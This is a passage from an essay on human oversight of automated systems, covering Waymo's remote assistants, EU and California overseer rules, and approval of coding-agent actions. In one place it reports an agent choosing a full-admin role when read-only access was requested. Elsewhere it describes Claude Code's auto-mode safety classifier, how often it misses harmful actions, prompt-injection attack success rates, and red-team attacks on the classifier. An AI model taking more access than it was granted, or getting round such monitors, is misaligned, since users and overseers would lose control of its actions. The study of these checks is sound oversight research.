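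The best evidence for the reply comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of breast screening in Sweden that Sánchez reviews. Among nearly 106,000 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.0 under the standard system of two readings, and their reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common in the AI group, so the higher detection rate did not come with more missed cases.

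Sánchez suggests that this succeeds because the AI points to a spot on the image and the radiologist can look at it, though nobody has tested this explanation directly. A diagnosis in fluent prose is much harder to check, because checking it takes nearly as much work as making one. Showing the reader the machine's reasoning does not necessarily solve this. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that physicians who had received a biased answer from the model were no less misled after seeing its reasoning.

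MASAI counted the cancers that radiologists and AI found together, not the occasions when a radiologist corrected the AI, so it does not refute Green. It does show that people and machines can work well together when people can easily check the machine's output. In most of Green's examples, checking is harder. A judge who reads that a defendant has a high risk of reoffending cannot check the prediction, because it concerns the future. Remote assistants are more like the radiologists, because they can see the bus on the screen. Green's objection is therefore very strong for risk scores but much weaker for robotaxis.

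An organisation can easily promise its overseers time and authority, but it is hard for outsiders to tell whether it has provided them. Deployers could resolve this by planting errors in their own systems, under safe conditions, and publishing how many their overseers catch. A company that has never run such a test doesn't know whether its overseers are effective, even if they are certified.

### Less than two minutes a ride

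Waymo's staffing figures give an idea of how much time is available. With its 70 or so assistants on duty at any moment, the company was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in February 2026, according to Waymo. Over a week that comes to:

70 assistants × 24 hours × 7 days = 11,760 assistant-hours

11,760 hours × 60 minutes ÷ 400,000 rides ≈ 1.8 minutes per ride

This is an upper limit because the 1.8 minutes include the time assistants spend waiting for a question, and some of the 70 belong to the Event Response Team, which has other work.

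Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* (2026) presents Waymo's staffing figures as proof that the cars handle nearly everything alone. Waymo has 3,000 cars, or about 43 per assistant, whereas Chinese regulators long required roughly one assistant for every three cars. Seventy people could not drive 3,000 cars remotely, but the figures do not show how often the cars request help.

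Waymo told Senator Markey that these exchanges "typically last only seconds", The Verge reported. If the average were 20 seconds, an invented figure, assistants working without a pause could answer about five questions per ride. If the cars sent one question every ten rides, the same assistants would be idle about 98% of the time. The published staffing is consistent with either rate. Only the companies know which is closer to the truth, and all seven that Markey wrote to refused to say how often their assistants step in, according to his office.

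A weekly average also doesn't show the hours when many cars need help at once. On an ordinary day, cars run into unrelated problems, such as a delivery van or a burst pipe, so their questions arrive separately. At 20 seconds per question, 70 assistants can answer 210 questions a minute. If 1,000 cars send questions at once, the last one waits nearly five minutes. If more skilled assistants took more care and spent 40 seconds on each question, that wait would double, and a standard that made assistants harder to hire could lengthen it further.

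### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and put out the traffic lights. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and the cars got through 7,000 dark signals, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). But sometimes a car first sent a person a request for a "confirmation check". With so many signals out, these requests overwhelmed Waymo's ability to answer them, the company said in a statement reported by Smart Cities Dive.

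Cars waiting for an answer stood still in the road. Waymo's fleet made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, according to the California State Assembly's briefing. City dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and once waited on hold for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive to demand that the cars leave the streets.

People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases, according to *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* (2026), the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's account of a March hearing. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

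City officials complained at the hearing that Waymo's responses were slow and unreliable, which is a different problem from the wrong answer in Austin. Stricter exams would not have shortened the queue. The confirmation checks were a sensible precaution on a normal day, when a second opinion takes a few seconds, but during the blackout they left cars blocking the streets. A rule that made cars consult people more often could have the same effect. Similarly, users of AI agents stop reading approval requests when there are too many of them.

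Waymo's remedies mostly addressed load. It changed the software to give cars information about regional power cuts, trained its hotline staff further and set up a system for prioritizing problems. At the hearing, its representatives would not say when the company would have more capacity to respond or give its ratio of remote operators to cars, although it had published worldwide figures for operators and cars two weeks earlier.

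Since 1 July 2026, California has required companies to have enough staff to answer calls from emergency officials, such as firefighters and dispatchers, within 30 seconds whenever their cars are on public roads. Whoever answers must know what is happening around the car. The deadline does not apply to questions that the cars send.

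## Who should approve the actions of an AI agent

During the San Francisco blackout, robotaxis stood in the road while they waited for a person to answer their requests. An AI agent can usually wait an hour or even a weekend for approval, so the people who set it up have far more choice about who answers than a robotaxi company has.

The approver could be the user who started the agent, an employee of the deployer, or a licensed professional in the field that the action touches. Suppose a tax software company's agent is filling in someone's return and is about to claim part of the rent as a home office expense. Only the user knows whether the room is really used as an office. An employee of the software company can see whether the agent has been making the same claim for thousands of other customers. A tax adviser knows whether the law allows it. Any of them could approve the claim in good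 faith and miss a mistake that would be obvious to one of the others.

Users know better than anyone else what they meant. Only they can say whether "the old project" included the folder of photographs. But many users can't understand the command on the screen, and they may never think about the people outside the conversation whom the action affects.

An employee can get to know the agent, see hundreds of its requests and notice when something has changed. The deployer can also give that employee the authority to switch the agent off for everyone. However, the employee does not know what the user intended and often lacks time. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, expects the overseer to be an ordinary member of staff and argues that oversight has to be a real job.

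Licensed professionals have passed an outside exam in their field, and they have a personal reason to take care because a regulator can revoke their licence. But they are expensive, and their licence covers the field rather than the software. A pharmacist who would spot a dangerous dose at once may not realise that a command will erase the prescription database.

If an action affects only the user, the user's consent is usually enough. If it affects other people, the EU and California have taken very different approaches.

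### The EU AI Act's standard for overseers

The EU AI Act's oversight rules cover only high-risk systems, which are mostly systems for certain listed purposes, such as sifting CVs, and safety components of regulated products. *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), an article on the legal blog Data Protection Report, reports the European Commission's position that adding a person doesn't change a system's classification, so a company can't avoid the high-risk class by having someone approve every action.

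An agent that can do almost any office task is harder to classify. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat a system as high-risk if its maker presents it as suitable for all kinds of work and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. A business that uses a general-purpose agent to sift CVs may also take on the maker's legal duties.

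Those duties include Article 14, which requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the design must enable overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong
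- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse what it has done
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

A personnel manager who is shown a line of code and two buttons would struggle to interpret the agent's output as required. The requirement on automation bias offers less protection than it appears to, since planted errors still misled the physicians in Pakistan after their training.

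Article 26(2), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, separately requires deployers to give oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". These requirements are sensible because an employee who spots a mistake needs the authority to stop the agent, and even one with full authority can't review 600 requests properly in a morning.

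The Act is strictest about remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If, for illustration, each person wrongly confirmed one in five false matches and their mistakes were independent, both would confirm only one in 25. The second check adds much less if both people defer to the same machine, because their mistakes are then not independent. Lawmakers can also exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities from the requirement where they consider two checks disproportionate. Those authorities are among the most likely users, and their mistakes can deprive someone of their liberty.

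None of these oversight duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products. A high-risk system already in use by the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Companies replace the models inside their agents every few months, so whether the Act covers an agent already in use may depend on whether a new model counts as a significant change.

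Article 4, on AI literacy, already applies, and it covers any AI system that a business uses, including an ordinary coding agent. It used to require companies to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since July 2026 they have only had to "take measures to support the development" of it, taking into account what staff already know and whom the system affects. The new text adds that companies need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". Lawmakers relaxed the duty on the grounds that it burdened businesses, especially smaller ones. Article 4 is now the Act's only competence rule for most people who approve an agent's actions at work in the EU, and their employer can comply with it even if they learn nothing.

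### What the Act leaves to the deployer

The Act has no exam for overseers, no register of them and no test of whether someone has the "necessary" competence. Article 26(3) also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. The Commission has promised guidelines on what deployers must do, but for now they have to work it out for themselves. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists missing documentation of human oversight among the gaps in companies' preparations.

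Organisations that certify high-risk AI systems in the EU must apply to a public authority for designation, using official codes to specify the kinds of system they are competent to assess. The Digital Omnibus added the list of codes, including one for "Agentic AI". So an organisation that inspects an agent before it goes on sale has to satisfy an authority that it understands agents, while the person who approves the agent's actions every day only has to satisfy an employer.

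Leaving the standard open makes sense because high-risk systems include hiring software and face recognition, and an exam that covered both would test very little that either job needs. But the deployer then decides what is necessary, and an authority may not ask about that decision until something has gone wrong.

The EU AI Act's rule on records may be more useful for checking human oversight than its competence requirement. Deployers of high-risk systems must keep the system-generated logs they control for at least six months. If those logs record how long each approval took and what happened next, an inspector could see that someone had approved 400 actions in an hour, which would be better evidence about the oversight than a training certificate.

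### Where only a clinician may refuse

California's SB 1120, a 2024 health insurance law, specifies who may deny or modify care in utilization review, in which an insurer checks whether the treatment a doctor has requested is medically necessary. According to AGORA's archived copy of the law, *California SB 1120* (2024), software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues", may deny or modify a request on those grounds. That person must consider the requesting doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

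A medical licence alone is not enough, because a licensed dermatologist may not be competent to refuse a request for a heart operation. The insurer must also give the requesting doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for a refusal, which makes careless refusals awkward.

Before SB 1120, California law already required licensed clinicians to make decisions about medical necessity, according to the State Assembly's analysis of the bill. The legislature therefore didn't have to invent a qualification for overseeing AI. SB 1120 kept the rule and added conditions on the software. For example, the software must be open to inspection and must not base a decision solely on data about groups of patients.

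Under the law, ordinary staff at the insurer may approve a request but not refuse one. A wrong refusal can deprive a patient of an operation, whereas a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money for treatment that a doctor has already recommended. For an agent that makes payments, approval is the riskier decision, so a similar rule would let anyone refuse a large transfer from a client's account but require a qualified person to approve it.

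Like the AI Act, SB 1120 has the weakness of setting no minimum time for decisions. It sets only a maximum, normally five business days, or 72 hours in urgent cases. Software may still draft a recommendation, and a doctor who reads "not medically necessary" before opening the file could be swayed by it, much as the radiologists were by a wrong grade beside the mammogram. The state inspects insurers periodically, which should eventually reveal a pattern of ten-second refusals, and it can fine them for each failure.

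A state bill summarised by the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) would apply the same idea beyond insurance. It would bar AI from independently performing clinical functions that require a licence and from directing unlicensed staff to perform them. The second ban matters for agents because a clinic could otherwise appoint a receptionist to approve clinical decisions made by the software.

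This approach depends on an existing profession, such as medicine, that has examiners, licences and a way to remove people. Nobody is licensed to delete files, issue refunds or change a shared database, although an agent can do serious damage with any of these actions. The person approving them will be a user or an employee, and how carefully that person reads what is on the screen matters a great deal.

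### How people answer an agent's requests

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accepted 93% of permission requests, according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article the company published earlier in 2026. By August the figure was 97%, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

On its own, a high approval rate is very weak evidence that nobody reads the requests, though people often cite it as proof. If only one action in 200 is harmful, a perfect approver would still approve 99.5% of requests.

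An experiment that Anthropic described in August is much better evidence. A research vendor supplied 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one (nothing dangerous ran). Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

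Anthropic gave the same commands to its auto mode, in which a classifier decides whether an action may go ahead. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that the classifier would have allowed, and neither stopped the remaining 110. Adding a typical tester to the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

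The testers had little to lose because they were working in a test environment rather than on their own code. Someone whose thesis was at stake would probably check more carefully. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make auto mode the default. Still, a drop from 17% to 5% within one session is hard to explain except by the testers losing concentration.

The main gap on qualifications is that Anthropic gives no breakdown by expertise. A security engineer might have caught half the commands, or might have become as bored as everyone else.

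Users become less inclined to approve each step as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions, found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, while those with 750 or more used it over 40% of the time. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

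These findings are compatible, because a newcomer who approves every step has little reason to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to watch for mistakes. *The human in the loop illusion*, a commentary in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, likewise says the data show more than "nobody reviews anything". But Anthropic did not measure whether the interruptions came at the right moments. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have been more confident from the start, since those who disliked the product had left by then.

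Many users had largely given up on individual approvals before Anthropic changed the default. By June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let some commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of its individual requests for approval. The difference shows that users read plans, but not that they catch more harm this way, since many of the rejections must be about taste rather than danger. Plans are written in ordinary language and concern what the user wants, which the user knows best.

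### What still reaches a person

Since August 2026, auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans, and in October Anthropic announced that it would extend this default to most of its other apps. A person now sees only a small part of what the agent does. Anthropic's engineering article describes how the software sorts the agent's actions.

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead. So do actions that the user has specifically allowed in advance, unless the permission is so broad that it would cover almost anything.
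2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because the user can review and undo them later.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including commands and anything that affects outside services. It compares the action with the user's instructions and with rules on what to block. It doesn't see the agent's own explanations, so the agent cannot talk it round.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to the person.

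In one case inside Anthropic, an employee asked for read-only access to billing information, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. The classifier detected the mismatch. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a comparable mode called Auto-review. Trajectory Labs, a firm that Anthropic commissioned, tested whether malicious text in the material an agent reads could make it act harmfully. Attacks on an OpenAI model succeeded 5.8% of the time with Auto-review, compared with 19% when the agent had full access and no reviewer. None of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's models in auto mode, but hardly any did without it either, so that result is stronger evidence of the models' resistance than of the classifier's effectiveness.

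The classifier did worse in Anthropic's earlier tests on real mistakes, missing 17% of 52 cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the test leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. A user who says "clean up" may or may not mean "delete the shared copy". A second classifier or a licensed expert would also have to guess, but the user can answer immediately. Doubts about consent should therefore go to the user, even if the user has no qualifications.

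Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It doesn't say how qualified they should be.

### A thousand actions, five of them harmful

An invented example shows how much depends on where in the approval process the qualified person is placed. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which five are harmful. An unqualified approver catches 40% of the harmful actions they see, a qualified one catches 80%, and both spend a minute on each action. In the lower half of the table, a filter passes 950 actions and escalates 50, including four of the five harmful ones.

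| Approver | Actions reviewed | Harmful actions stopped, on average | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | All 1,000 | 2 | Nearly 17 hours |
| Qualified | All 1,000 | 4 | Nearly 17 hours |
| Unqualified | 50 escalated | 1.6 | 50 minutes |
| Qualified | 50 escalated | 3.2 | 50 minutes |

The filter cuts the time the qualified approver spends per harmful action stopped from 250 minutes to about 16. If the approver also read the other 950 actions, it would take almost 16 more hours and stop less than one more harmful action.

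The example favors people who read everything, because it assumes they are as alert at the thousandth action as at the first. After 50 requests, Anthropic's testers were missing about 95% of dangerous commands. They caught 13.6% overall, and at that rate an approver who read all 1,000 actions would stop fewer than one of the five harmful ones. Someone who reviews 50 actions and finds that one in 12 is harmful has much more reason to stay alert.

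A deployer or legislator who can afford only a few hours of qualified work should spend them on escalated actions. Requiring qualifications of everyone who clicks "approve" would cost far more, and the qualified people would spend most of their time reviewing harmless file edits.

That conclusion depends on how many harmful actions the filter finds. The example assumes four of the five. If the filter found only two, the qualified reviewer would stop 1.6 on average, fewer than an unqualified person who read everything with steady attention. With these numbers, the filter must find more than half of the harmful actions to be worth using. False alarms matter less. In the example, the filter wrongly escalates 46 harmless actions, a rate more than ten times the one Anthropic reported on its own employees' work, and the review still takes under an hour.

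The fifth harmful action is the most worrying because nobody sees it. If it refused someone a loan, it might also count as a decision based solely on automated processing under Article 22 of the GDPR. Random checks find such actions slowly. A reviewer who sampled 50 of the 950 would find the harmful one about 5% of the time, and would have to check around 2,800 actions like these 950 for a 95% chance of finding one that was harmful. Planting harmful requests under safe conditions, as the vendor did with the testers, is a much faster way to measure the filter. The deployer should repeat the test whenever the filter or the agent changes. When Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's classifier with artificial cases, the classifier missed 12% of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards.

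A filter can also work well but target the wrong kind of harm. Anthropic built its classifier to stop actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. Changing a dose from 5 to 50 milligrams in a patient's file is a small, reversible edit within the user's own systems, so a filter designed for programmers might well let it through. A pharmacist would stop the change immediately, but would never see it if the filter did not flag it.

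SB 1120 avoids this problem because it sends every refusal on medical grounds to a clinician, regardless of the software's confidence score. This rule is better where a profession is already licensed and the law can name the type of action, such as refusing treatment or changing a prescription. It would not work for ordinary coding, where almost any command can be harmless or disastrous depending on the circumstances. A filter backed by a competent employee is more practical there.

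In both arrangements, someone decides in advance what a person will see. Organisations that use auto mode can edit which outside systems the classifier treats as trusted, which actions it blocks and which exceptions it allows. One careless exception could let through thousands of actions that no approver can refuse. If a deployer can afford only one highly qualified person, that person should write the escalation rules before reviewing any requests. Article 26(2) covers the people to whom a deployer assigns oversight, which may not include an administrator who edited a settings file once.

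## Whose law binds an overseer, and who can be punished under it

A competence standard does little good if the state that sets it has no jurisdiction over the overseers. Lawyers divide jurisdiction into the power to make rules for a person, the power to judge that person in the state's courts, and the power to enforce the judgment by collecting money, withdrawing a permit or making an arrest.

A state usually has all three powers within its own territory but often only some of them abroad, because international law lets it make rules about some acts in other countries but forbids it to send its police into another country without that country's permission.

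### A wrong answer from Manila

Suppose an assistant in Manila tells a Waymo in Phoenix that a lane is clear. The car relies on the answer and hits a cyclist, who survives with serious injuries.

Arizona can probably make rules for the assistant. Its criminal code covers an offence if either the conduct or a result that forms part of the offence occurs in the state, and the injury happened in Phoenix.

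The assistant's case is harder. If the cyclist sued, an Arizona court would ask whether the assistant had directed their own conduct at the state. Answering a question from a car in Phoenix seems to qualify. But the assistant's lawyer could reply that the dispatch software chose the car, and the assistant would have answered a car in Atlanta the same way.

Arizona's power is weakest in enforcement. Its police cannot arrest anyone in Manila. The United States and the Philippines have an extradition treaty, but it covers only offences that both countries can punish with more than a year in prison, and a careless answer about a lane might not be one. A cyclist who won damages in Arizona would have to start a new case in the Philippines to collect them, and the assistant could argue there that the Arizona court had no jurisdiction. Even if the cyclist won both cases, the assistant probably could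 not pay the hospital bill.

Most of these difficulties would disappear if the assistant worked in Novi, Michigan, because the US Constitution requires each state to honour the others' court judgments. Suing Waymo instead of the assistant would also avoid most of them, because the company keeps cars and depots in Phoenix regardless of where its assistants work.

### Where a remote act takes place

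Courts had to decide where a remote act happens long before robotaxis existed. In 1926 a French steamer, the *Lotus*, struck a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight Turkish people. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch, who had been aboard the *Lotus* during the collision. The Permanent Court of International Justice ruled in 1927, on its president's casting vote, that international law did not forbid the prosecution, because the officer's mistake had taken effect on the Turkish ship. Turkey could enforce its judgment only because the officer had come ashore.

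The place where harm occurs does not always determine who can prosecute. Countries later agreed by treaty that after a collision on the high seas, only the country whose flag the ship flies or the officer's home country may prosecute. Otherwise, sailors could face a different criminal code with every collision, because they meet ships from all over the world. An assistant who responds to cars in several states in one morning could object to local prosecution for the same reason.

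The clearest modern answer comes from telemedicine. US states generally treat medical care as given where the patient is, so a doctor in Colorado who treats someone in California by video needs a California licence. Christian Hageseth, a Colorado psychiatrist with no California licence, prescribed an antidepressant over the internet to a student in California, who later killed himself. A California appeal court ruled in 2007 that the state could prosecute Hageseth for practising there without a licence, even though he had been outside California throughout. In 2009 a judge sentenced him to nine months in jail.

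The rule exists because the patient's state has the duty to protect the patient and will have to deal with the consequences if the treatment goes wrong. The patient can complain to a nearby medical board, which has the power to revoke the licence.

States have made several exceptions where a full licence seemed excessive:

- Many let a doctor elsewhere advise a local doctor, who remains responsible for the patient.
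- Many also allow emergency help or short follow-up care for an existing patient.
- Florida lets clinicians from other states register instead of obtaining a full licence. They must name an agent in Florida who can receive legal papers for them, which makes them much easier to sue.
- Federal law lets doctors at the Department of Veterans Affairs treat veterans in any state.

Groups of states have also signed compacts. The Interstate Medical Licensure Compact, which most states have joined, speeds up applications, but the doctor still gets a separate licence from each state and pays for each one. The Nurse Licensure Compact instead lets a nurse with a multistate licence treat patients in any member state, but the nurse must follow the law of the state where the patient is. That state can withdraw the nurse's right to practise there, and the nurse's home state can withdraw the licence.

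### One assistant, ten states

The reasoning behind the telemedicine rule applies even more strongly to remote assistants than to doctors. A patient chooses the doctor and knows the doctor's name, but the children beside the school bus in Austin had not chosen anyone and could hardly be expected to know that a complaint about the assistant's answer might belong in Michigan. If only one place can have jurisdiction, it should be the place where the car is.

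But it doesn't follow that each assistant needs a licence from every state. Keeping Waymo's 70 assistants on duty around the clock takes roughly 294 people if each works 40 hours a week. If ten states each required a separate licence, those people would need 2,940 licences in total. A doctor can spread the cost of a licence over a long relationship with a patient, but an assistant may deal with a car for 20 seconds and never encounter it again.

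The company could instead give each state its own team, but then cars would wait longer. Suppose it split 70 assistants into ten teams of seven, with questions arriving at random and keeping everyone busy about 70% of the time. By the standard queueing formula, about one question in three would have to wait for a free assistant. In a single pool of 70 with the same workload, only about one in 200 would. These numbers are invented, and if assistants are idle most of the day, the difference on an ordinary day would be smaller. During a local emergency, though, that state's team could not get help from assistants in other states.

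The nurses' compact is a better model. Under a similar arrangement, every state would recognise an overseer's single qualification, and the overseer would have to follow the law of the state where the car is. Ordinary driving licences already work much like this. A driver from Michigan may drive in Texas without a Texas licence but has to follow Texas traffic law, such as its rules on stopping for school buses.

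Waymo could argue that its assistants need no licence under the exception for consultations. On this argument, the assistant is like the distant specialist and the car is like the local doctor who makes the decision. That exception makes sense because the local doctor has examined the patient and is competent to reject bad advice. A car is in a similar position when it checks a suggested path, but less so when it has to ask whether a bus is loading children, because it is then relying on the assistant for a judgement it could not make itself.

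### Holding the company answerable

A state can avoid most of these problems by regulating the company, which wants to keep using the state's roads. Texas, for example, treats the owner of an automated driving system as the vehicle's operator under traffic law. Police in Austin can therefore cite Waymo when one of its cars illegally passes a school bus, without having to find out who responded to the car's request for help or where that person was.

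California requires a company to have a permit to test or deploy driverless cars, and to prove in advance that it can pay damages through insurance, its own funds or a bond, according to Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington. The Department of Motor Vehicles can revoke the permit if the cars pose "an unreasonable risk", a term that the regulations do not define.

Until April 2026, the DMV could respond to a breach of its rules only by suspending or revoking the permit, and it hesitated to do so. In August 2023, when Cruise's robotaxis were blocking emergency vehicles, the department persuaded the company to halve its fleet, according to the California State Assembly's briefing. That October, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the person 20 feet. The DMV withdrew Cruise's driverless permit after claims that the company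 had paused a video of the crash before the dragging began. Cruise never got the permit back, and General Motors later stopped funding the service.

The new rules let the DMV impose smaller penalties. It can reduce the size of a fleet, restrict the area, road type, weather or hours in which the cars operate, or require a person on board. The company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction once it has data showing it has fixed the problem. This is an improvement, because a regulator whose only penalty is drastic may not impose any.

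On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reported that several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt. The company then "temporarily restricted freeway operations", according to a spokesperson quoted in Digital Journal's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026). It did so in every state, although California could ban the cars only from its own roads.

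California did not need authority over any individual to impose the ban. Nor did it have to find out whether a remote assistant had answered a question from one of those cars, or whether that person was in Michigan or Manila. Waymo, which holds the logs, has to find that out because it wants to operate on the freeways again.

California's other new tool is weaker. A police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company, which must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer saw a clear danger of injury. The notice carries no set penalty. The police do not have to send the DMV a copy, so the department depends on the company to report itself. A human driver would pay a fine and, after enough tickets, lose their licence. (The two accounts of the rules disagree on when the notices began: the Assembly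 briefing gives January 2026 and Inside Global Tech gives July.)

Notices could still become useful if the DMV counted them. For instance, it could announce that a certain number per million miles would lead to a smaller fleet.

### Britain's licensed operator

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides corporate responsibility for a self-driving vehicle between two roles. One company is responsible for whether the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. If the vehicle travels with nobody on board who could take over, a licensed operator is also responsible for the journey, including detecting and responding to problems. The same company can hold both roles.

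The operator's licence covers the work of remote assistants. If a car blocks a junction because nobody answered its request for help, the operator is responsible, even if the software worked as its maker promised. Regulators can order the operator to correct a fault, make amends to people it has harmed, or pay a fine, and they can take away its licence. In California, one permit holder is responsible for both the software and the staffing, which is simpler. The British arrangement will be more useful if taxi firms start running cars that other companies built.

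The operator scheme still depends on detailed regulations, so it has no track record yet. A separate permit scheme for automated passenger services, under Part 5 of the Act, has allowed driverless trials since 15 May 2026. But when Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September, they used the older licensing route for private hire cars (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). Every car has a licensed driver who is legally responsible throughout the journey, even while the software is driving. When the service began, no company had completed even the first stage of the new permit process in London.

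### The case for binding individuals too

If the company always pays the penalty, an assistant who answers without looking may risk no more than their job. A company can also treat fines as a cost of doing business, but few people would see a criminal record that way. Personal penalties might therefore prevent some harm that company penalties would not.

Penalties prevent some kinds of mistake better than others. The radiologists who accepted wrong suggestions about mammograms were trying to get the answer right, and the threat of a fine would not have helped them see the tumour. Penalties are more likely to deter things people choose to do, such as working drunk, lending a colleague a login, or clicking "No" to every question to finish early.

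A professional duty also gives people a reason to refuse unsafe orders. Suppose a manager, facing a queue of stalled cars, tells assistants to answer every question within five seconds. An assistant who could lose a licence for careless answers can cite that risk when refusing, much as a pilot can when an airline wants a flight to leave in bad weather. But this only works if the law also protects the assistant from dismissal. Someone employed by a contractor abroad, whose contract the company can end at short notice, would find it hard to refuse.

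In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish made the main argument against punishing individuals. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in complex automated systems, the nearest human operator may similarly absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 loss of Air France Flight 447. In both, much of the blame fell on operators who were struggling with confusing information from their machines.

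In March 2018 a self-driving test car run by Uber killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. The National Transportation Safety Board named that distraction as the probable cause, but it also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its supervision of its drivers. The software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

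Elish argues from case studies, which cannot establish how often this happens, and Vasquez had been careless. But Arizona had all three powers over both the driver and the company, and only the driver was convicted of a crime. The private hire drivers in London are in a similar position to Vasquez. If Wayve's software makes a mistake at a crossing, the authorities will look first at the person whose hands were hovering over the wheel.

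A state that gives itself more power over individual assistants may therefore use that power instead of its power over the company. This objection applies more strongly to fines and prison than to removal from the job. Arizona could require Waymo to close the account of any assistant who had answered recklessly. It could also require the company to name an agent in Phoenix to receive legal papers for its overseas staff, as Florida requires of distant clinicians. Arizona would then have some power over an assistant in Manila without needing to arrest anyone.

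Criminal penalties make more sense for recklessness and deceit, at any level of the company. The British Act makes it a crime to give regulators false information about safety, and the people responsible for that information can be liable as well as the company. Those people tend to be managers, who have more say over how the system works than an assistant does.

### Content moderators who sue the platform

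Laws on content moderation mostly do not hold individual reviewers liable. Under the Digital Services Act, for example, the EU can fine a very large platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, but a contractor's employee who misreads a post pays nothing. The most important dispute over jurisdiction in this field is in Kenya, where the overseers are suing the company.

An outsourcing firm called Sama ran Meta's first content review centre in sub-Saharan Africa, in Nairobi. Nothias, in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*, describes three cases that followed. Daniel Motaung, a South African who had moderated content there, sued Meta and Sama in May 2022 over pay, working conditions and poor mental health support. Meta replied that a Kenyan labour court had no jurisdiction over it because it was incorporated in the United States and Ireland. Motaung's lawyers argued that the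 company offered its products in Kenya and earned advertising revenue there. In February 2023 the court refused to remove Meta from the case.

Meta had meanwhile decided to close the Nairobi centre, eliminating more than 200 jobs. In March 2023, 183 moderators sued over their dismissal and claimed that Meta had told its next contractor not to hire them. A judge held that Meta was their "true employer", partly because they did the work on Facebook's own software. That reasoning could matter to any company that hires overseers through a vendor. A remote assistant in the Philippines who works on Waymo's tools, under Waymo's certificates, could make a similar argument in a Philippine court, though that court would not have to follow the Kenyan ruling.

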